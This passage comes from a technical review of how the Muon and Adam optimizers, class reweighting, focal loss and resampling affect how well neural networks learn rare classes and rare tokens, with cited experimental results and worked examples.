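Both optimizers quickly learned the most frequent people. On the rarest, Muon reached 97.6%, Adam 26.4%, and gradient descent with momentum 12.6%. Using Muon only for the value, attention output and feed-forward matrices gave 95.4%, and using it only for queries and keys gave 28.6%. So the layers that accounted for the gain in validation loss also account for the gain on rare people.

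Muon did not learn the facts about everyone at the same speed, though. After 5,000 steps, it had nearly finished learning those about people with 96 pairs but got only a third of the answers right for people with six. Adam's accuracy was also still rising, and it might have caught up with more steps. The experiment shows that Muon greatly shortens the delay for rare facts but does not show that it removes the delay. The task also tests recall of facts from the training data, so it measures the training gap more than the ability to generalise.

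The rare items in this task are people rather than tokens. The biographies draw on only about 300 employers, so a company's name can be common even if a particular employee is rare. When Wang and colleagues gave everyone the same number of pairs, Muon and Adam performed about equally well, although the token frequencies still followed Zipf's law. Muon's advantage over Adam in this task therefore depended on how unevenly the pairs were spread across people, and skewed token frequencies alone were not enough to produce it.

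Wang and colleagues also trained the 160-million-weight model on ordinary text from WikiText-103 and compared losses by token frequency. Adam and Muon had similar training losses on the most frequent tokens, but Muon's advantage grew steadily as tokens became rarer. Losses on rare tokens also varied more between runs with Adam than with Muon.

### What one step does in theory

Wang and colleagues prove how unevenly one step treats frequent and rare facts under these assumptions:

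- A single matrix, starting at zero, stores $K$ facts. The keys are perpendicular and have length one, and so do the values.
- The model picks among the $K$ values with a softmax and minimises the cross-entropy loss over the whole dataset.
- There are only two frequencies, one for common facts and one for rare facts.
- No optimizer uses running averages, so sign descent stands in for Adam.

They choose the step size so that the best-learned fact reaches a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and then look at the worst-learned one.

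For gradient descent, the result follows from a short calculation. At the start, every value has probability $1/K$, and a step of size $\eta$ raises the correct logit of fact $k$ above the others by $\eta p_k$, where $p_k$ is the fact's frequency. A common fact needs a margin of about $\log(K/\varepsilon)$ to reach probability $1-\varepsilon$. If a rare fact has $r$ times the frequency of a common one, its margin is $r$ times as large, and its probability is about

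$$\frac1K\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\right)^{r} = \varepsilon^{-r}K^{\,r-1}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 facts and the most common fifth make up 80% of the examples, so $r$ is 1/16. When the common facts reach a probability of 90%, the probability of the rare ones has risen only from 0.10% to 0.18%.

With Muon, every fact gets nearly the same margin, and the worst-learned fact has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon\,(1+O(\log K/K))$. In the example, the rare facts would also have probabilities close to 90%. Wang and colleagues extend this result to many steps. For sign descent, the outcome depends on the vectors that represent the facts. It can match Muon if no two facts share a weight, but for some other perpendicular vectors, the probability of the worst-learned fact is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-0.7}K^{-0.3}$, which goes to zero as the number of facts grows.

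The theorem shows that sign descent can fail on rare facts, but not how often Adam does so in real networks. Its assumption that the vectors are perpendicular has some support from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, where the average angle between the vectors of 3,000 facts was close to 90 degrees. But some of those vectors could still be very similar, and $K$ perpendicular keys need at least $K$ dimensions. Overlap between keys may be one reason Muon still learned the rarest people last.

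### Imbalanced images and TinyStories

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, study performance on new data. In their theoretical model, the examples of class $c$ scatter around a mean vector of length $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the means of different classes are perpendicular. A linear classifier with squared error has to learn one number per class, which starts at zero and should end at

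$$a_c = \frac{\mu\,p_c}{\mu^2 p_c+\sigma^2}$$

After time $t$, gradient descent has reached $a_c\,(1-e^{-(\mu^2p_c+\sigma^2)t})$, which approaches the target $a_c$ faster for frequent classes. Spectral descent has reached $\min(t, a_c)$, so it moves at the same rate for every class until it reaches the target.

In one of the paper's examples, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. At $t = 0.62$, spectral descent has just finished learning the rarest class and is 77% of the way to its target for the most frequent one. At the same $t$, gradient descent is 18% of the way for the rarest class and 32% for the most frequent. Times are again comparable only within a method, but the two methods learn the classes in opposite order.

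Under further conditions on the class frequencies, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that spectral descent has a lower class-balanced loss than gradient descent until it has fitted the rarest class. They prove a similar advantage over gradient descent with normalised step lengths, so the direction of the update matters here as well. But all three methods end at the same solution, so in this model spectral descent generalises better on rare classes only if training stops early.

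Image networks showed a similar pattern. Vasudeva and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 20 and compared Muon with normalised gradient descent and sign descent, all with momentum. All three had similar test accuracy on the large classes, but Muon was more accurate on the small ones, particularly early in training.

Small transformers were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and scored on how often the right token was their first guess or among their first five. On new stories, accuracy improved faster with Muon than with Adam or gradient descent, for both rare and frequent tokens. This is evidence that Muon speeds up learning in general, but it doesn't show by itself that Muon favours rare tokens.

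Adam compared more favourably with Muon on tasks where the rare groups were not classes. Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Negation often predicts the answer, and the hard groups are the sentence pairs where it misleads. Adam did better than Muon on the worst group. On recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, the two were about equal after enough fine-tuning. Both networks had already learned useful features before fine-tuning, which may have left less for Muon to balance.

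### Representations of rare tokens

A wider feed-forward layer gives a model more dimensions in which to represent tokens, but training may leave most of them nearly unused. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, measure how many dimensions a group of tokens really uses. They collect the layer's hidden vectors for these tokens and compute the variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal direction. The hard rank is then

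$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $R$ equals $D$. If one direction dominates, $R$ is close to one.

Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models, the base version of which has 160 million weights. They varied the width $D$ of the feed-forward layers over an eightfold range and fitted $R \propto D^\beta$. They sorted tokens into three groups, each making up a third of all occurrences.

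| Tokens | AdamW, $\beta$ | Muon, $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Middle | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Rare | 0.44 | 1.02 |

For rare tokens, doubling the width would multiply the hard rank by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon. In a model with 350 million weights, the exponents for rare tokens were similar, at 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon. Some of the fits are loose, especially for AdamW, so the difference between the optimizers is more reliable than the exact exponents. The increase from AdamW to Muon was largest for the middle group.

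A higher rank does not necessarily improve predictions. Jha and Reagen compared AdamW with a version of Dion, an optimizer related to Muon that updates only some of a matrix's singular directions. When AdamW trained for twice as many steps, the two had similar perplexity, but the exponent for rare tokens was 0.18 with AdamW and 0.40 with Dion. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well overall while using their dimensions very differently. There is fairly good evidence that Muon gives rare tokens richer representations, but the claim that these representations lower the loss on rare tokens is not well supported.

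### Muon, AdamW and gradient descent compared

Lezane and colleagues ask how long training can keep favouring the majority. They assume that the gradient of the minority part of the loss has norm at most $\psi(\|\theta\|+D)$, where $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $D$ is a constant, and $\psi$ is a number that is small if the minority has few examples. At first, a small optimizer step cannot raise the majority loss for any minority that satisfies this bound. The entry time is the moment when this guarantee ends.

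If the loss starts at a height $\Delta$ above its minimum, the entry time is at most

| Update | Bound on entry time |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\Delta/(\psi^2D^2)$ |
| Sign descent | $\Delta/(\psi D\,\bar M)$ |
| Spectral descent | $\Delta/(\psi D\,\bar R)$ |

Here $\bar M$ is the average square root of the number of nonzero gradient entries, and $\bar R$ is the average square root of the number of nonzero singular values. Making the minority ten times weaker raises the bound 100-fold for gradient descent and, if these averages stay the same, tenfold for the other two.

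The bounds give no reason to prefer Muon to Adam. $\bar M$ and $\bar R$ are the average lengths of the two kinds of update, so both methods have the same limit, $\Delta/(\psi D)$, on how far the weights can move before entry. The same limit holds for gradient descent, which takes longer because its steps shrink with the gradient. Lezane and colleagues also warn that comparing upper bounds does not prove that one method enters earlier than another on the same problem. Entry also does not mean that the network has learned the minority.

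Their experiments separate the three. They removed most of the car pictures from CIFAR-10 and trained a network with each optimizer, without momentum. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over iterations 1 to 30 and three runs.

| | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 96.48 | 91.82 | 86.04 |
| Other classes | 98.39 | 95.45 | 92.92 |
| Difference | 1.91 | 3.63 | 6.88 |

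Accuracy on both groups reached 99% after iteration 40, so these figures reflect learning speed, not final quality. Lezane and colleagues also switched off both of AdamW's running averages, which makes it almost the same as sign descent. This setup suits a test of the theory but doesn't show how Muon compares with AdamW in normal use.

They trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103 for 2,000 steps with momentum and counted the rarest 5% of tokens as the minority. The loss on these tokens rose throughout training with gradient descent, but rose at first and then fell with AdamW and Muon. The gradient descent run may have been at a disadvantage because its step size was 0.02, while Glentis and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for a model of similar size.

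Lezane and colleagues compared each group's loss with that of a fully pretrained GPT-2 Small. By step 2,000, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss than the pretrained one on rare tokens but a higher loss on the other tokens. Its loss on those other tokens was still falling, so Muon had not made them worse in absolute terms. Lezane and colleagues suggest that further training might close the remaining gap on frequent tokens. The pretrained model had probably not seen these Wikipedia articles, which would make it easier to beat on rare names and terms. These are also training losses, so the lead on rare tokens might be smaller on new text.

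### The curvature explanation

Several of the same researchers who proposed the associative-memory account have since put forward another explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, approximate how much an update $Z$ (the amount subtracted from the weights) lowers the loss:

$$\text{decrease} \approx \langle G, Z\rangle - \tfrac12\langle Z, H[Z]\rangle$$

The first term measures how well the update $Z$ lines up with the gradient $G$, and the second is a penalty for the curvature $H$. Dividing $\langle Z, H[Z]\rangle$ by the squared length of $Z$ gives the directional sharpness, which is the curvature along the update, regardless of its length.

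They measured these terms in a model with 124 million weights, comparing Adam and Muon at the same validation loss. The first term and the length of the updates were similar for the two optimizers. Adam's directional sharpness was on average 1.76 times Muon's, so curvature offset more of the reduction in loss from each of Adam's steps.

To test whether skewed data cause this, they trained small models on an artificial language whose token frequencies they could make more or less skewed. The figures are relative to Muon without added skew.

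| Skew added | Adam's sharpness | Muon's sharpness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Strongest | 2.38 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Adding skew widened the difference, but more than half of it was there without any added skew. Balancing rare and frequent tokens therefore can't fully explain Muon's lower curvature penalty, unless the artificial language was already uneven enough to cause the difference seen without added skew.

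The theoretical part of the argument is weaker. The researchers prove that Muon encounters lower average sharpness than gradient descent on quadratic losses where a few directions have high curvature and the gradient mostly points along them. They leave Adam out of the proof and justify this with simulations in which it behaves much like gradient descent on these losses.

The two explanations are compatible, and the researchers call them complementary. Kunstner and colleagues found that once a network has begun to learn frequent classes, these classes produce both large gradients and high curvature. An update that gives all singular directions equal size puts less of its length into those directions and more into flat ones, where rare classes are likely to be. But the curvature measurements concern the average loss, so they don't show which tokens benefit. The biography task is better evidence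 about the frequency gap, because it measures rare items directly and Muon's lead nearly disappears when all facts are equally common.

### Costs

The Newton–Schulz iterations require extra computation. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$, five iterations of the simple version take about $20m^2n$ arithmetic operations. Running a minibatch of $T$ tokens through the same matrix and computing its gradient takes about $6mnT$, so the iterations increase computation by a fraction of roughly $3.3\,m/T$. For $m = 768$, the increase is 0.5% with half a million tokens per minibatch but 62% with 4,096, so Muon is much less attractive for small minibatches. The iterations also need the whole matrix at once, which is inconvenient when a large training run splits it across processors. However, Muon needs only half of Adam's extra memory, because it stores one running sum per weight instead of two.

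Versions of Muon that use less compute can lose its benefit for rare tokens. Jha and Reagen measured an exponent of 0.88 for rare tokens when Dion updated half of the possible singular directions, not far below Muon's 1.02. When Dion updated only one sixteenth of the directions, the exponent fell to 0.40, about the same as AdamW's.

Estimates of how much Muon improves overall training efficiency vary. Wang and colleagues cite one comparison in which Muon was 1.4 times as fast as Adam in models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, and another in which Muon remained about twice as efficient even at 32 billion.

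Muon also doesn't replace AdamW completely. It only works on matrices, so another optimizer has to train biases and normalisation weights, and AdamW usually trains the embeddings and the output layer as well. With small minibatches, Adam's bias against rare tokens therefore still affects their output weights. A spectral update could not give every token its own equal step in the output layer either, because a layer with 50,000 tokens and 768 features has at most 768 singular directions.

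## Reweighting and resampling the training data

Reweighting makes each rare example count for more in the loss, and resampling makes it appear more often in training. Both change the loss the network minimizes, whereas Adam and Muon change the steps it takes to lower a given loss.

### Class weights

Reweighting multiplies the loss of every example by a factor $\alpha_c$ that depends on its class, so the average loss becomes

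$$L_\alpha = \sum_c \alpha_c\,\pi_c\,\ell_c$$

The simplest choice is inverse-frequency weights, $\alpha_c = 1/(C\pi_c)$ for $C$ classes. The frequencies then cancel, and the loss is the unweighted mean of the class losses. In the 99:1 problem, a network that gives the majority class 99% probability on every input has an ordinary loss of 0.056, far below the untrained network's 0.69. With inverse-frequency weights its loss is 2.3, while the untrained network's is still 0.69, so learning only the base rate now raises the loss.

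Cui and colleagues note that inverse-frequency weights have performed poorly on large real-world datasets, and that some researchers use the inverse square root of the frequency instead. Their own proposal starts from the idea that pictures of the same class overlap, so 5,000 pictures don't contain 100 times as much information as 50. Suppose a class has $M$ distinct prototypes, and $E_{n-1}$ is the expected number that the first $n-1$ pictures cover. The next picture repeats a covered prototype with probability $E_{n-1}/M$ and otherwise adds a new one. With $\beta = (M-1)/M$, this gives

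$$E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta},\qquad \alpha_c \propto \frac{1}{E_{n_c}}$$

They call $E_n$ the effective number of samples. Nobody knows $M$ for each class, so they use one value of $\beta$ for all classes in a dataset. A $\beta$ of zero gives all classes equal weights, and the weights approach inverse class frequency as $\beta$ approaches one.

For classes of 5,000 and 50 pictures, $\beta = 0.999$, which corresponds to 1,000 prototypes per class, gives effective numbers of 993 and 49. A picture from the rare class then counts about 20 times as much as one from the frequent class.

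| Weights | Weight of a rare picture ÷ weight of a frequent one |
|---|---|
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.99$ | 2.5 |
| Inverse square root | 10 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.999$ | 20 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.9999$ | 79 |
| Inverse frequency | 100 |

Strong weights can lower the test error or raise it. When Cui and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 200, weights with $\beta = 0.9999$ lowered the error from 34.3% to 31.1%. On CIFAR-100 with the same ratio, they raised it from 65.2% to 74.5%. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower classes of CIFAR-100, which should have fewer prototypes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same $\beta$ lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 44.3% to 42.9% when the ratio was 10. The smallest class has 50 pictures at a ratio of 10 but only two or three at a ratio of 200, where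 each counts roughly 200 times as much as a picture from the largest class. The network probably fits the peculiarities of those few pictures at the expense of everything else.

### Focal loss

Focal loss sets the weight of each example by how well the network already predicts it. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, an example keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 81% if it gives 0.1.

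Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed this loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) for networks that find objects by checking about 100,000 candidate locations in each picture. Nearly all of these locations show only background. Suppose there are 1,000 background locations for every object, and the network assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 at each background location and 0.1 at the object. The object then contributes 19% of the cross-entropy loss but more than 99.9% of the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$.

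Lin and colleagues compared focal loss with ordinary class weights of $\alpha$ for objects and $1-\alpha$ for background. They scored the networks by average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 100. Equal weights gave 30.2, and the best class weights, with $\alpha = 0.75$, gave 31.1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.999, close to inverse-frequency weighting, gave 25.1. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ reached 34.0 with its best setting, $\alpha = 0.25$. This setting gives objects a lower class weight than background, and it worked because the focal factor had already removed most of the loss from easy background locations.

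Focal loss does much less for long-tailed classification. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, Cui and colleagues measured a test error of 61.7% with cross-entropy and 61.3% to 61.6% with three settings of focal loss. Zhu and colleagues point out that head classes also contain many hard examples, so weighting by difficulty only partly rebalances the classes. The focal factor also falls to nearly zero once the network has memorised an example. A network that has fitted its five warbler pictures learns almost nothing more from them, even if it misclassifies every new warbler.

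### Oversampling and undersampling

Resampling changes how often each example appears in training instead of how much it counts. Kang and colleagues, in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, write the probability of drawing the next example from class $c$ as

$$\frac{n_c^{\,q}}{\sum_d n_d^{\,q}}$$

With $q = 1$, every example is equally likely, as in ordinary training. With $q = 0$, every class is equally likely, which is class-balanced sampling. Square-root sampling uses $q = \tfrac12$.

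Class-balanced sampling is a form of oversampling, since it repeats the pictures of rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, 90 epochs of the usual length would show each picture from a class of five about 2,100 times and each picture from the largest class about eight times. The network can overfit to those five pictures, even though they are randomly cropped each time. Undersampling avoids the repeats by discarding pictures from the frequent classes. With one class of 5,000 pictures and another of 50, it would discard 4,950 of the 5,050 pictures, or 98%. Zhu and colleagues consider undersampling unattractive for this reason, while oversampling remains popular.

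Weighting a class by a factor of ten and drawing it ten times as often have the same effect on the average gradient. Lin and colleagues therefore describe a fixed ratio of objects to background in each minibatch as an implicit class weight. The two methods differ in how much the gradient varies between minibatches. With ordinary sampling and inverse-frequency weights, a minibatch of 128 from the classes of 5,000 and 50 contains 1.3 rare pictures on average, and 28% of minibatches contain none. Each rare picture's gradient counts 100 times as much as that of a frequent one, and the total weight of the rare class has a standard deviation of 88% of its mean across minibatches. Class-balanced sampling puts about 64 rare pictures in each minibatch, which reduces the standard deviation to 9% of the mean.

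With very small steps, the noise averages out, and reweighting and resampling should produce much the same network. With ordinary steps, a few heavily weighted examples can cause sudden jumps in the loss, and reducing the step size to avoid them slows learning on every class. Resampling gives smoother gradients, but they still come from the same 50 pictures.

### Why class weights can lose their effect

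Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights may stop mattering if training continues long enough. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test pictures that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, this share was no longer clearly related to the weights.

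Networks trained with different weightings also made similar decisions on individual pictures. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote within each group. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% agreement among networks with the same weighting but different random starts. Majority voting raises the first figure by removing some of the randomness, so the weighting may still have had an effect, but the comparison shows that any such effect was small.

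A small example shows why this happens. Suppose the training data are a single example of one class at $x = -1$ and one of the other at $x = +1$, and the second has a weight of $\alpha$. If the logit of the second class is $wx + b$ and that of the first is zero, the weighted loss for large $w$ is about

$$\alpha\,e^{-(w+b)} + e^{-(w-b)}$$

For a given $w$, the best bias is $b = \tfrac12\log\alpha$, which puts the decision boundary at $x = -\log\alpha/(2w)$. With $\alpha = 256$, the boundary is at −0.55 when $w = 5$ but at −0.055 when $w = 50$. Both examples are on the correct side in either case, so the network can always lower its loss by increasing $w$. As $w$ grows, the boundary moves back toward the middle, where it would be without reweighting. It moves slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially with $w$, so $w$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

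Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a more general proof by Soudry and colleagues. The proof shows that when a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy on data that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of either class. This boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of how the effect of weights fades in deep networks, based on margins and the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to end at particular solutions among the many that fit the data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still improve a bound on the error after a finite number of steps, both through the margin and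 by bringing the training distribution closer to the target distribution.

Stopping training early can preserve some of the effect of weighting, and how much remains depends on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The predictions of the most extremely weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning BERT usually lasts three or four.

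An L2 penalty on the weights, which acts much like weight decay, also preserved part of the effect of the class weights. In the small example, the penalty keeps $w$ from growing, so the boundary stays off-centre. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty, which has no principled connection to the class weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit $w$ and did not preserve the effect. Class weights also kept some influence in a residual network with batch normalisation, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. Li, Xiao and colleagues prove that a class-balanced loss restores a symmetric geometry, but they fix the lengths of all vectors, so the network can't cancel the effect of the class weights by scaling up its logits.

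Most of these experiments used balanced data, but Byrd and Lipton also removed cats or dogs from the training set and weighted the loss to compensate. The networks still assigned more test pictures to the larger class. Byrd and Lipton suggest undersampling instead when there is enough data. By the margin argument, undersampling has a lasting effect because removing examples can move the boundary. Repeating examples doesn't move any points, so the effect of oversampling should also fade in a network without a penalty on its weights. Fang and colleagues greatly improved recall by repeating six pictures per class, but weight decay may have preserved the effect.

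This applies only to a network that has separated its training data. The uncorrected ImageNet-LT network misclassifies most of its training images from tail classes, and a language model that reads its text only once can't predict every token with near certainty. Class weights should still affect the result in both cases.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kang and colleagues rebalanced a network's predictions by retraining only its last layer. They first trained the whole network on the natural distribution. Then they froze the other layers, reset the last one to random values, and trained it for ten more epochs with class-balanced sampling. They compared this method with several sampling schemes on ImageNet-LT, using a 50-layer network. The table shows test recall in per cent.

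| Training | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Square-root sampling | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Gradual change from natural to class-balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Natural, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Natural, then last layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

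Class-balanced sampling throughout training lowered head recall by 4.1 points and raised tail recall by 7.8. Retraining only the last layer reduced head recall by 4.4 points but raised tail recall by 19.3. Retraining the whole network with class-balanced sampling did worse on every group and lost more than ten points on head classes.

These results suggest that class-balanced sampling harms the features. A network that sees each head picture only a few times and the same tail pictures thousands of times has less varied data to learn from. In the last layer, the imbalance does more harm than the loss of variety. Kang and colleagues conclude that skewed data might not be an obstacle to learning good features. They support this with a variant that keeps the directions of the last layer's weight vectors and learns one scaling factor per class. It reached an average recall of 49.9%, slightly better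 than retraining the whole layer, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the vectors' relative lengths.

On Places-LT, retraining the last layer raised tail recall from 8.2% to 24.9% and lowered head recall from 45.7% to 42.0%. That network was pretrained on the full, roughly balanced ImageNet, so this result is weaker evidence about learning features from skewed data. On iNaturalist, retraining the last layer after 200 epochs of feature learning raised average recall only from 65.8% to 67.6%.

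The method does not close the frequency gap. On ImageNet-LT, tail recall is still less than half of head recall.

### Fine-tuning vision-language models

A model pretrained on large amounts of web data might not need rebalancing. Park, Kim and Ro (2026) tested this in *TARS* with Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion weights that takes pictures and text as input. They fine-tuned it to name species of squirrels, damselflies and birds, and to find and name insect pests in photographs. It had to write each name without a list of options. The table shows recall, or the F-measure for pests, for head classes, tail classes and overall, in that order.

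| Fine-tuning | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 86.7 / 42.9 / 57.4 | 77.8 / 43.5 / 57.0 | 92.7 / 65.8 / 78.2 | 67.3 / 23.8 / 48.9 |
| Focal loss | 86.7 / 45.2 / 61.1 | 75.6 / 44.9 / 57.0 | 91.8 / 68.3 / 78.7 | 66.6 / 31.1 / 50.2 |
| Class weights | 86.7 / 45.2 / 61.1 | 77.8 / 44.9 / 59.1 | 91.7 / 69.2 / 79.1 | 67.2 / 28.4 / 51.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 90.0 / 54.8 / 65.7 | 73.3 / 43.5 / 54.3 | 89.6 / 73.9 / 81.0 | 63.6 / 37.3 / 50.7 |

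Even with pretraining, plain fine-tuning left tail classes 27 to 44 points behind head classes. Class-balanced sampling improved tail classes by 8 to 14 points on three of the four tasks, more than any other method. On the fourth, damselflies, it did not help tail classes and lowered head recall by 4.5 points. Focal loss and class weights produced smaller improvements and smaller declines.

Some of these differences rest on very few pictures. Judging by the percentages, the squirrel test has 42 tail-class pictures, so focal loss and class weights each got one more right than the plain loss, and class-balanced sampling got five more. The bird and pest results are probably more reliable.

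Park and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question. This often lowered tail recall, for example from 45.2% to 40.5% on squirrels when the model had first been trained with focal loss. Rare classes still appeared less often in training, and the model learns nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong. On the squirrel tail classes, it gave a mix of right and wrong answers in 59% of cases.

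Their remedy, TARS, also uses class weights, multiplying each class's signal by a factor of at least 1 that grows with both the class's rarity and the fine-tuned model's error rate on it. After class-balanced fine-tuning, TARS raised tail recall from 54.8% to 60.3% on squirrels and from 43.5% to 51.7% on damselflies. Updating the error rates during training gave slightly lower tail recall on squirrels than keeping them fixed. They suggest that the extra weight may shrink as the model fits its rare training examples, before it can recognise new ones, a weakness that focal loss shares.

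### What rebalancing does to probabilities

Cross-entropy without weights is lowest when the network predicts the true probability $P(c \mid x)$ of each class. With class weights, the best prediction is instead

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_d \alpha_d\,P(d\mid x)}$$

Class-balanced sampling has the same effect as inverse-frequency weights. In the 99:1 problem, suppose an input has a 10% chance of belonging to the minority class. A network trained perfectly with either method gives the minority class a probability of 92%. That would be right if the two classes were equally common where the network is used. If the ratio there is still 99:1, classifying such inputs as minority gives a false alarm nine times out of ten.

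Because of this distortion, rebalancing can improve recall on a balanced test set while lowering accuracy on data with the original skew. More data or longer training will not remove the distortion, because it comes from the changed loss. If the network has reached the minimum of the weighted loss, you can correct the distortion by dividing each probability by its class weight and rescaling the results to sum to one.

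Focal loss distorts probabilities in another way. With two classes and $\gamma = 2$, if the true probability of a class is 90%, the loss is lowest when the network predicts about 69%. The network still picks the more likely class, but its confidence is too low.

### Upweighting rare tokens

Distorted probabilities matter more in a language model, because it has to produce text with the same frequencies as real text. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of tokens and a certain surname one in a million, and that in some context the true probability is 50% for "the" and 0.1% for the surname. With inverse-frequency weights, the prediction that minimizes the loss gives the surname 100 times the probability of "the".

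Milder weights can still speed up training. In the weighted quadratic, reducing the error to 1% takes 4,600 steps for class 1,000 and 230,000 for class 50,000. Inverse-square-root weights cut these to about 140 and about 1,000 steps. The weights do no harm in the quadratic because every class can reach its own minimum, but real tokens compete for probability, so weights also move the minimum.

Kunstner and colleagues tested both kinds of weights with gradient descent on four problems and measured the ordinary, unweighted training loss. Inverse-square-root weights consistently improved on plain gradient descent, although they caused spikes in the loss on barcoded MNIST. Inverse-frequency weights were even better on barcoded MNIST and a linear model, but worse on newspaper text and the skewed ImageNet subset. With these weights, gradient descent and Adam performed similarly on the *weighted*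 loss, so gradient descent could handle the rebalanced problem, but this did not solve the original, unweighted problem.

Adding class weights to Adam did not improve on Adam alone. This makes sense if Adam acts like sign descent, because sign descent would take the same steps in the weighted quadratic with any positive class weights. The results from upweighting rare tokens are good evidence that imbalance slows gradient descent, but the technique is much less useful to someone who already trains with Adam.

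Shao (2025), in *Power-Law Decay Loss for Text Generation Finetuning*, proposes a family that includes both kinds of weights:

$$\alpha_v = \frac{1}{(f_v+\epsilon)^{a}}$$

Here $f_v$ is the frequency of token $v$, the exponent $a$ sets the strength of the reweighting, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the Zipf example, the top 1,000 tokens carry 66% of the weight in the ordinary loss, about 14% with $a = \tfrac12$ and 2% with $a = 1$. Shao warns that a large exponent could suppress common function words and make the text less grammatical, but reports no experiments that test whether rare tokens improve or fluency suffers. The constant $\epsilon$ also reduces the weight of very rare tokens. If $f_v$ is a share of the text and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the upper end of Shao's range, then with $a = 1$ a one-in-a-million token gets only half its intended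 weight.

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrow their weights from document search. For a token that occurs $\text{tf}$ times in its own sequence and appears in $\text{df}$ of the last $S$ sequences, the weight is proportional to

$$\text{tf}\cdot\left(\log\frac{1+S}{1+\text{df}}+1\right)$$

Li and colleagues then rescale the weights to average one. The second factor is larger for rare tokens, but the first grows with repetition and can outweigh it. In their main experiment, $S$ was 128 and a sequence had 256 tokens. A word that appears once in a single sequence gets a weight of 5.2 before rescaling. If "the" makes up 5% of a sequence and occurs in all of them, it gets 13. The formula is intended to reduce the weight of common words, but it doesn't do so reliably.

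Li and colleagues inserted 100 passages ten times each into the training data, fine-tuned five models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights, and measured how much text the models reproduced word for word. When they trained only small matrices added to each model, the longest exact match was 14% shorter on average than with the ordinary loss. When they trained all the weights of the smallest model, it fell by 58%, from 8.3 to 3.5 tokens. Perplexity on new text and scores on summarisation and question answering stayed about the same. The results show less memorisation, but they don't show whether the frequency gap shrank, because none of the tests separates rare tokens from frequent ones.

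Resampling tokens is harder than resampling pictures, because a model needs the frequent words around a rare one as context. But BERT learns by filling in hidden tokens, usually a random 15% of the text, so researchers can hide rare tokens more often without changing the text. In *Weighted Sampling for Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose which tokens to hide with a probability proportional to the inverse square root of their frequency, setting a minimum frequency for extremely rare ones. In a second version, the probability was proportional to $e^{\ell/0.2}$, where $\ell$ is the latest loss on that token.

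They continued training a finished BERT model on Wikipedia text and tested how well its sentence representations matched human ratings of similarity. The average correlation was 57.7 out of 100 after training with random choices, 59.2 with frequency-based choices and 63.2 with loss-based ones. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the loss-based version scored 83.2 and the random version 82.3.

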